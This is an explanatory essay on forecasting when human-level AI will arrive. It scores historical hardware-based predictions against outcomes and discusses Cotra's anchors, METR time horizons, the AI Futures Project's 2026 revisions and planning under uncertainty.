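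The evidence available in 2020 explains part of the late date without social pressure. If Cotra had used the image study's 1.7-fold yearly gain without lowering it, the formula would have given about 2045, and a twofold gain would have given 2041. Her decision to round down, the step most open to suspicion, accounts for about seven of the twenty years between 2032 and 2052. Social pressure could also have affected her horizon lengths and anchor weights, where she had far more freedom, but outsiders can't test that.

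A forecaster can guard against the same suspicion by writing down each input and its source before calculating the date, and then publishing the dates that other people's inputs give. Cotra did much of the second step by releasing her spreadsheet. Sarma and colleagues report that models of this kind now mostly point to the 2030s. They want independent organisations to test the models' assumptions and compare the predictions with what happens.

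## Comparing past hardware forecasts with what happened

People were using hardware to forecast when human-level AI would arrive long before Cotra. Some of their dates have passed, and several more fall within the next few years. Each forecast predicts both how powerful computers would be by a certain date and what they would then be able to do, and these two predictions are best scored separately.

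Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, predicted that in about fifty years a computer with 10⁹ bits of storage would play the imitation game, now called the Turing test, so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of telling it from a human after five minutes of questions. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, thought it "more probable than not" that people would build a machine far beyond any human intellect before 2000. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

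Chalmers cites two other forecasts. Yudkowsky extrapolated hardware trends in 1996 and arrived at 2021, but later withdrew the estimate. Kurzweil gave 2030 in his 2005 book. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, published his forecast on his blog around 2010.

| Forecast | Hardware predicted | Hardware that came | Ability predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | 10⁹ bits of storage by about 2000 | Home computers had that much working memory in 2000 | Doing well at the imitation game by about 2000 |
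| Good, 1965 | A billion pulses a second in large computers by 1980 | About 80 million in 1980, a billion around 2000 | Ultraintelligent machine, probably before 2000 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ operations a second for $10 million by 2010 and for $1,000 by 2030 | 2003 and 2016 | Robots with human intelligence common by 2038 |
| Vinge, 1993 | Computers equal to the brain between 2002 and 2032, the majority view at a workshop he cites | 10¹⁴ operations a second in 2005, 10¹⁷ in 2018 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 |
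| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Speed doubling every two years | Growth at least that fast | Singularity by 2021 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Supercomputers at 10¹⁴ by 2004–2008 and 10¹⁷ by 2015–2024 | 2005 and 2018 | A case for superintelligence by 2033 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ instructions a second and 100 terabytes in home computers before 2030 | The speed by 2025, but not the memory | Every human skill by about 2048 |
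| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ for $1,000 by about 2020 | About 3 × 10¹³ | Passing the Turing test by 2029 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ in supercomputers by about 2013 and for $1,000 by about 2020 | Supercomputers in 2011, but $1,000 still buys far less | Human-level AI by 2030 |
| Moravec, 2009 | 10¹⁴ in home computers between 2029 and 2039 | By 2025 | Robots more intelligent than people well before 2050 |
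| Legg, about 2010 | Continued exponential growth, with no single target | Growth continued | Human-level AI, most likely in 2025, with a mean of 2028 |

### Turing and Good

Turing's storage figure was almost exactly right, since home computers in 2000 commonly had 128 megabytes of memory, or about 10⁹ bits. But no program of that time came close to the ability he predicted, and his date was about 25 years too early. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, interrogators who chatted with GPT-4.5 and a person for five minutes judged the model to be the human 73% of the time.

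Turing badly underestimated what the task would take. At 16 bits each, GPT-3's parameters need about 2,800 times the storage he predicted. He also thought computers might already be fast enough. The computers of 1950 carried out about a thousand instructions a second, while GPT-3 needs about 350 billion operations for each word-fragment it writes. He thought the main problem was programming, and calculated that about sixty people, each writing a thousand digits of program a day, might finish the work in fifty years. He wanted a quicker method, so he suggested building a simple "child" program and teaching it, which is much closer to how OpenAI made GPT-4.5.

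Good was about 20 years too early on the speed of large computers, and his date for ultraintelligence has also passed. That date was already later than the 1978 he had guessed in Good (1962). His description of the machine was much more accurate. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn partly by reinforcement and be highly skilled with language. He thought simulating every neuron in a brain might cost $100 billion, but doubted that anyone would provide more than about £100 million.

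### Bostrom and Kurzweil

Bostrom got both his hardware dates right. IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 2005, and he noted that year that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have accompanied it.

For software, Bostrom made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would understand the brain's learning methods well enough to copy them by about 2012. AlexNet started the deep learning boom that year, but the match is a coincidence because AlexNet learned by backpropagation, which traces a network's errors back through its layers to adjust each connection. Bostrom had written that backpropagation was biologically unrealistic and worked well only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons. AlexNet had about 650,000, and developers still use backpropagation to train far larger networks.

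Nick Bostrom's case for superintelligence by 2033 is hard to judge as a forecast, because he explained in 2008 that he had outlined only the arguments in favour and that he put the probability below 50%.

Kurzweil was right about supercomputers but much too optimistic about cheap machines. In 2020 a graphics card costing under $1,000 ran at about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, nearly 700 times slower than he had predicted in 1999. Chalmers says the 2030 date is based on when people could emulate a whole brain, which nobody is close to doing. Kurzweil's prediction for the Turing test may still come true on time. GPT-4.5 has passed a five-minute version, but the version he bet on in 2002 involves two-hour interviews.

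### Moravec's cheap brain

Moravec predicted in 1998 that 100 million MIPS (10¹⁴ instructions per second), his estimate for the brain, would be available in home computers before 2030. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for video games, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money. It runs at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 32-bit precision. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, the card matches his figure almost exactly. The conversion Grace used lowers the target to 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which the $699 RTX 3080 reached in 2020.

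This comparison is generous to Moravec's forecast in some ways. Shops often charged far more than the list price, and a graphics card reaches its peak speed only on work that it can split into thousands of parallel calculations. A fast desktop processor, which is closer to what Moravec was measuring, runs at roughly a million MIPS, a hundredth of his target. But running neural networks consists largely of parallel calculations, so the graphics card is the fairer test for AI.

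The computing power available to AI programs grew more slowly than the one doubling a year that Moravec observed. AI programs had about 500 MIPS in 1998, and reaching 100 million MIPS takes 17.6 doublings. At one doubling a year, they would have reached that level around 2015. They reached it around 2025, at a pace of one doubling every 18 months. Moravec's forecast was right only because his date left room for a slowdown.

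He was wrong to expect that the machine that matched the brain's speed would also match its memory. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 1/3,000 of the 100 terabytes he estimated for the brain.

In 2009 Moravec revised his forecast and made it less accurate. According to Grace, he thought that cost reductions had slowed since 1990, put a home computer at about 10,000 MIPS, and expected the gap to human-level hardware to take another 20 or 30 years to close. He should have extrapolated from graphics cards instead, since ones that cost a few hundred dollars already ran at about 10¹² FLOP/s.

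### Skill and luck in Moravec's forecast

Capable AI arrived in the same decade as the cheap hardware Moravec had forecast. This looks like strong support for his view, stated in *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), that growth in computing power sets the pace for intelligent machines. Some of his reasoning was right. He expected large computers "at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in a robot, to learn from huge sets of examples, and manufacturers to copy the result into many cheaper machines. AI companies now do roughly this. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best models able to run on a single consumer graphics card were only about a year behind the leading ones.

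However, he underestimated how much computation would go into training AI. A computer 1,000 times as powerful as his estimate for the brain would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. Training PaLM took slightly fewer than that, but training Grok 4 took about 160 times that number.

Moravec was worse at predicting the economics. In 1998 supercomputers could already do a few million MIPS, but he thought nobwould use a $20 million machine to develop one artificial human when human labour was so cheap. This contradicts his point about copying, because a company that trains one system can copy it and sell its work to millions of customers. Companies have since spent far more than $20 million on single training runs, and the leading models run in data centres.

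Correcting only the economics of Moravec's forecast would have made it less accurate. Grace argued that a machine able to replace a $50-an-hour worker for three years would be worth about $1 million, so somebody would build it long before the price fell to Moravec's limit of $1,000. With his estimate for the brain, that makes the date a bit over a decade earlier, around 2009, when AI was still far from human level. Two errors in Moravec's forecast happened to offset each other. His price limit was far too low, which made his date later, and he neglected the cost and difficulty of training, which made it earlier.

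He also predicted the order in which machines would acquire human abilities. He compared computing power to a flood that had already covered arithmetic and was reaching chess and theorem proving, with locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks. Machines have been slow to acquire physical skills, as he predicted. But AI could hold a fluent conversation years before it could prove important new theorems, so he was at least partly wrong about social interaction.

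Moravec was right that AI would need far more computing power and that computing power would become cheap, but he seems to have gotten the decade right mostly by luck.

### Chalmers's surprise

Chalmers rejected hardware extrapolation in 2010 and said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades. After 16 years, AI has nearly met his standard, which was the ability of an average human. This doesn't prove that his probability was unreasonable, since he never said that human-level AI was impossible in that time, but people who extrapolated from hardware came closer.

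In 2005 a supercomputer passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, but little followed because nobody had suitable software. Chalmers's objection explains this better than Moravec's theory does. But Chalmers was wrong to expect a long wait because the right algorithms were missing. An unknown algorithm might take five years to find or fifty, and in fact researchers already had backpropagation and mainly lacked data and computing power. Two years after his paper appeared, researchers trained AlexNet on two graphics cards made for video games.

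Muehlhauser, who also gave hardware extrapolation very little weight, did better by giving a wide range. In 2016 he confidently predicted that human-level AI would not arrive within ten years, and he gave a 70% chance that it would take between 10 and 120 years. The first prediction has held by his definition of human-level AI, which covers 95% of occupations. However, AI is now much closer to human level than a typical date in that range would imply.

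### Armstrong and Sotala's study

The best-known study of such predictions is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). It used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. If a forecaster had predicted only a weaker or a superhuman AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

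Predictions of when human-level AI would arrive often differed by fifty years. Many gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, including 21 of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it, since only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

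Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted conclusion, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's, came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that their database had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, which put Moravec, Kurzweil and Good in both the expert and non-expert groups. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace had found the mistake because he and Armstrong had published their data.

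Armstrong then compared the forecasters by field:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, though the data are sparse. The people most optimistic about general AI may have chosen to work on it for that reason, so the differences don't show who knew more.

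The preference for dates about 20 years away remains after the correction, and it should make us more suspicious of recent successes. Someone who said "twenty years" every year from 1950 would have been wrong for decades before starting to look right around 2005 to 2010. Legg's mean date was about 18 years away, and Moravec's 1998 range began 22 years away. However, the resemblance between failed and current predictions is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because only predictions with fairly near dates could have failed by 2012.

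Armstrong and Sotala also criticised the argument that AI will arrive when computers match the brain. They distinguished progress by grind (steady work and money) from progress by insight. Grind is fairly predictable, but a hardware forecaster has to show that AI needs no new insight, and few try. Their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. AI has since found original proofs, including OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, which suggests that enough computing power can sometimes produce insight too. The distinction is therefore less sharp than it looked in 2012, but that doesn't show that earlier forecasters could have known this.

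### What so few forecasts can show

The forecasts that people remember are unrepresentative. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual predictions in a similar collection came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. People who expect human-level AI early are also more likely to publish their forecasts. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in 1973, almost all expected human-level AI to take more than twenty years, and their answers were roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more. The 50-year answers implied a date of about 2023, which was at least as good as Moravec's forecast and came 25 years before it.

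The forecasts since 1990 also depend on one another. Vinge and Bostrom both cited Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, and Legg has said that Kurzweil's 1999 book influenced him. They all extended the same trend, so their agreement counts as little more than one successful forecast.

Suppose someone in 1998 gave Moravec's theory a 20% chance of being right, and gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving in the 2020s if the theory was right and 10% if it was wrong. If human-level AI then arrived this decade, the odds in favour of the theory would rise fivefold, from 1:4 to 5:4, which is a probability of 56%. This holds only if they chose Moravec's theory in advance. If forecasters had spread their dates over every decade of the century, one of them was bound to be right, and picking out that forecast afterwards would be almost no evidence for the theory behind it.

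Vague targets also make the forecasts harder to assess. "Singularity", "ultraintelligent machine" and "human-level AI" describe different achievements, so a lenient judge could say several of these forecasts had come true years before a strict judge would.

### Accurate hardware, inaccurate dates

Extrapolating computing speed has worked well. Bostrom and Moravec correctly forecast hardware 20 years or more ahead, though Kurzweil's forecasts of prices and Good's of processor speeds were far off. This fits a 2012 review by Mullins, cited by Muehlhauser, which found that trend analysis usually predicts technology better than expert judgement does. Armstrong, in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, reports a similar result from a later study of five cases, including Kurzweil's 1999 book.

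Predicting when AI will arrive from hardware trends has worked badly, because the forecaster must also assume how much computing power AI needs and how much someone will pay for it. The next table lists four estimates of the brain's speed and shows when computers reached each one, or will reach it if the recent trend of 1.49-fold growth a year continues.

| Estimate of the brain (operations a second) | Fastest supercomputer | Graphics card for about $1,000 in 1998 money |
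|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2002 | 2016 |
| 10¹⁴ | 2005 | 2025 |
| 10¹⁵ | 2008 | About 2031 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2018 | About 2042 |

Even someone who had known in 1998 exactly how computers would improve could have defended any date from 2002 to 2042. Good and Moravec both misjudged how much people would spend, and none of these forecasters had a reliable way to estimate how long the software would take.

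## Judging a near-term prediction from hardware

Hardware has been a poor way to choose a date for human-level AI, but it is still useful for checking a date that somebody else has proposed. The check compares the computing power that will be available by the predicted date with the range of plausible benchmarks:

1. If available power is far below every benchmark, hardware counts against the prediction.
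2. If it lies within their range, hardware permits the prediction but does not establish it.
3. If it is above them all, nobody can learn anything more about timing from the benchmarks.

Human-level AI needs both sufficient hardware and a method. When available computing power is far below the working range for the brain, an early date can be right only if every benchmark is too high. Good's 1962 guess of 1978 fails this check, because the fastest computers of 1978 performed about 10⁸ operations a second, a hundred-thousandth of the lowest figure in that range. This doesn't strictly rule out an early date, because biology doesn't set a minimum for the computing power needed.

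If the available hardware falls within the range of benchmarks, one of the lower benchmarks may be right, in which case only the method is missing. But hardware can pass a benchmark without anyone having the method, as happened with PaLM in 2022. If the hardware is above the range, it is already sufficient, so any further delay has another cause.

Anyone judging the prediction has to choose the benchmarks in advance. Someone who counts the simulation of single molecules, at 10⁴³ operations a second, can claim indefinitely that hardware is still too weak for some plausible design. If the only benchmark is the lowest estimate for the brain, they could have declared the matter settled in 2002.

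### Where December 2026 falls

The computing power available to run AI already exceeds the working range of estimates for the brain. Twenty-three B200 chips match the highest figure in that range, and the largest data centres have many thousands of times as much computing power. The observation that a chip now rivals the brain is therefore no longer a reason to expect human-level AI soon.

Training compute is within the range. The largest run by the end of 2026 probably used about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Cotra's anchors assume 2020 methods, so we have to multiply this figure by the gain from better methods since then.

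| Assumed yearly gain from better methods | Effective compute of the largest run | Anchors whose median it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.41× (Cotra's rate for the medium horizon) | 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP | Lifetime |
| 3× | 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP | Lifetime |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 5 × 10³³ FLOP | Lifetime, short horizon, genome |

In the middle row, the short-horizon anchor is less than half a year away if effective compute keeps growing 15-fold a year. The evolution anchor is almost nine years away even at that rate, so training compute will probably stay within the range well into the 2030s. Sarma and colleagues reach a compatible judgement by a different method. They rate trends in computing power as a highly robust signal but call compute "necessary but not sufficient", and they give their lowest rating to predictions of a specific year.

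We can apply the rule to two predictions from November 2026. The optimistic one comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This means an AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Effective compute could reach about 5 × 10³¹ FLOP by the end of 2027, which is within the range. The prediction is therefore consistent with the hardware, but the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

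Naam makes the sceptical prediction that superintelligence is further away than forecasts based on benchmarks suggest. The hardware evidence is consistent with this too, because there could still be a long wait after a few anchors have been passed. But it would not support the stronger claim that human-level AI is impossible this decade because computers are too weak. To choose between the two predictions, we need evidence about what AI can already do and how fast it is improving.

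### How METR measures time horizons

Many forecasters now extrapolate from AI's measured abilities instead of from the brain. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Assemble more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score.
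2. Pay skilled people to attempt them, and average the times of those who succeed. For some tasks METR has to rely on estimates.
3. Give each AI agent six attempts at each task, and check for cheating.
4. Fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs, and find where it crosses 50%.

One way to write such a curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 4 hours and *b* at 0.8, an agent succeeds on 75% of one-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is only about 42 minutes. The horizon measures a task's difficulty, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

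Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the calculation with more tasks and got a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period and 131 days, a little over four months, for models released since 2023. The older set of tasks had given 165 days for those models.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that GPT-4 could do four-minute tasks in March 2023, o1 could do 40-minute tasks in December 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks in February 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings from 12 hours. The trend would reach month-long tasks in June 2027 if the horizon doubles every 131 days, and in February 2028 if it doubles every 196 days.

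### Criticisms of time horizons

The simplest problem is noise. METR's range for Opus 4.6's time horizon was 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and left few that could show its upper limit. A forecast that starts from 66 hours instead of 5 reaches a one-month horizon 16 months earlier. In May METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its current tasks.

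The tasks also have clearer instructions and more definite tests of success than most work, in which people deal with colleagues, changing goals and disputed results. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. The people METR timed had no previous knowledge of the project, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can do roughly what a new freelancer could do in a day. An experienced employee might do the same work much faster. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all paid work.

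Naam adds evidence from inside the companies. He reports that from June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied.

OpenAI's published success rates for its research agents allow a rough check. Fitting the curve above to the rates for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks, with three and six hours as midpoints, gives a 50% horizon of just under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October. Both are far below METR's 12 hours for an older model, but the horizon doubled about every five months, almost as fast as METR's trend. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to about 17.

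Naam therefore seems right about the level of ability, and about growth if the AI has to be reliable. Growth looks much faster if a 50% success rate is enough. But two data points are very few for fitting a curve, and the mix of tasks may have changed.

METR has also tried measuring ability in money. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, in July 2026, which used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, each allowed up to $10,000 a run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, and only GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made meaningful improvements. The leading models have changed since then, but this kind of test bears more directly on whether AI can replace researchers,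 because it includes the cost of failed ideas.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research in 2027. By then Kokotajlo's median was 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The team kept 2027 because he still thought it was the single most likely year. The most likely year often comes before the median when a forecast includes many possible late dates.

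The project has since changed its dates several times, and also the milestone it forecasts:

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
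| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

A superhuman coder can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company can do, but faster and more cheaply. A company with an automated coder would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A superhuman researcher is even harder to build, because it must also choose which ideas to test. The shift from April to November 2026 is therefore larger than it appears from the dates.

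Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 because they had built better models and progress was slightly slower than they had expected. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) notes that this brought them closer to its more cautious forecast of 2032. FutureSearch had expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to slow the companies down. In April 2026 it moved its forecast only one year earlier, to 2031.

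That month, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave several reasons for returning to earlier dates. METR's new trend was faster, and new models had kept up with it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Coding agents had also become much more useful, and Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

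Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, this change alone brings the predicted date forward by about six months. The change was a judgement about how much ability is enough, which METR's data can't be used to determine. Partly for this reason, the project preferred by August to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Its predicted dates hardly changed.

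### The revision of November 2026

The latest change was mainly a response to METR's investigation of Anthropic. The Indian Express reported that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI's help alone would raise the speed to about 1.7 times the old rate, which is also the AI Futures Project's figure. Under Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the team's, the chance of such a large effect by November had been less than 4%.

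Lifland and colleagues made several new forecasts of when the superhuman researcher will arrive. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its ability to choose good experiments, gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI has automated gave late 2027. Employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The project's full model gave February 2027 when restricted to runs that matched the 1.7, and a later date when the team also required slower progress in May. The team estimates a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

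The agreement between these results is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them use data from Anthropic or its staff. Employees with access to the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, while the models were improving only about twice as fast. Either the employees were exaggerating, or something other than labour, such as computing power for experiments, was limiting progress.

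The 1.9 estimate is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case. Cotra, who now works at METR, takes the possibility of very rapid progress seriously but agrees that the debate needs far more concrete evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

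In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, which looks more reasonable. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that AI has sped up progress about 1.7-fold and a 40% chance that the effect is much smaller. If they put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at 60% in the first case and 20% in the second, the total is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 44%. This is high enough to take very seriously, and it hardly depends on the computing power of the brain.

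### Why some forecasts say 2028 and others 2050

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports much later dates for when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

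Part of the 22-year gap between OpenAI's date and the experts' comes from definitions. OpenAI's target covers one occupation, while the panel's forecast covers all non-physical ones, including those with little training data. OpenAI's date is also a goal that the company may miss, while a median is the date by which the forecaster thinks AI is as likely as not to succeed. The panel's condition makes its dates earlier than they would be in an unconditional forecast. The panel also answered in April and May, before most of this year's major proofs and before METR's report.

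The AI Futures Project's forecast for white-collar work can be compared more fairly with the panel's. Its milestone requires AI to be better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is at least about as demanding as the panel's milestone. Yet the team gives it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, about 20 years before the panel's medians. Different definitions can't explain much of that gap, so most of it must come from disagreement about how AI will develop, although some may come from the six months between the two forecasts.

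The main disagreement is probably over whether AI that automates AI research will quickly learn to do everything else. If it will, the definitions hardly matter, because the milestones will arrive within a year or two of each other. If each occupation instead needs its own data and years of adjustment, a forecast of an automated researcher in 2028 and a panel date of 2050 could both be right, but the AI Futures Project's forecast would be wrong.

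Short-term forecasting records don't settle this. Epoch AI analysed 421 people's predictions about AI in 2025. Their median forecast for the best score on the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. But they underestimated the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, expecting $16 billion when the figure was $30.4 billion. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the benchmarks as those who expected it later. Epoch AI cites Erdil as an example of someone who can expect rapid benchmark gains and still forecast a wait of decades, because he doubts that the benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues also note that people in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

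### Two misuses of uncertainty

A common mistake is to conclude that human-level AI must be far off because nobody knows when it will arrive. Alexander calls this the *safe uncertainty fallacy* in his review on Astral Codex Ten. Critics of Cotra's model noticed that it could be wrong, so they assumed that nothing unusual would happen soon. But the model's date was too late, and the model had given less than a 10% chance to a date as early as many forecasters' current median.

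Greater uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive usually makes a very early date more likely. Someone who is sure it will arrive between 2045 and 2055 gives 2030 a probability of zero. Suppose someone else also has a median of 2050 but knows so little that they assume a constant hazard rate. They would put half their probability on the next 24 years, including about 11% on the next four. They would also put 25% on dates after 2074, so uncertainty alone doesn't show that human-level AI is near.

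Even if human-level AI is inevitable, it does not follow that it is near. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that it will ever arrive and a 20% chance that it will arrive by 2030. If they become certain that it will arrive eventually, but learn nothing about when, their probability of arrival by 2030 rises only to 0.20/0.80, or 25%.

### Planning without a date

Sarma and colleagues advise governments, companies and funders to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. A military planner doesn't wait for agreement on the probability of a war before preparing for one. They suggest asking which policies would be useful whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Their examples include hiring technical experts, testing AI systems, tracking progress and building channels for international cooperation. If a policy makes sense only for one date, such as waiting to help displaced workers,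 policymakers should state that assumption so that people know when to reconsider it.

The argument for preparing early is that being unprepared may do far more harm than preparing too soon. If preparing means a loss of 1 unit and being caught unprepared means a loss of 20, preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of needing it exceeds 1/20, or 5%. Sarma and colleagues warn that this reasoning can justify almost any expense if one imagines a large enough disaster. Hasty rules also do harm that is hard to measure, such as research that nobody starts and small companies that can't afford to comply.

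They recommend different triggers for different policies. Safety and security measures should respond to the capabilities an AI system has demonstrated, even before its release, and should assume the shorter plausible timelines. Support for research should continue whatever the forecast. Help for workers can begin when jobs are lost and wages fall, but governments need to create the programmes beforehand because legislation and administration take years.

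Sarma and colleagues also name two developments that should make people reconsider a long timeline: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Both are hard to observe. Measurements from METR's tasks become unreliable at 16 hours, and AI companies hold most of the evidence about research automation. Sarma and colleagues want AI developers to track that automation in a standard, shareable form. They don't want such thresholds to trigger policies automatically, because people will dispute what reaching each one means.

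Annual reviews may be too slow. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed FrontierMath among the tests on which AI was well below expert level, and by September GPT-6 Astra had nearly completed its hardest tier. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of their proposals will not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right, so they prioritize measures that are quick to carry out. Mowshowitz similarly says that any plan should still work if the decisive events happen in 2027 and should not fail if they take longer.
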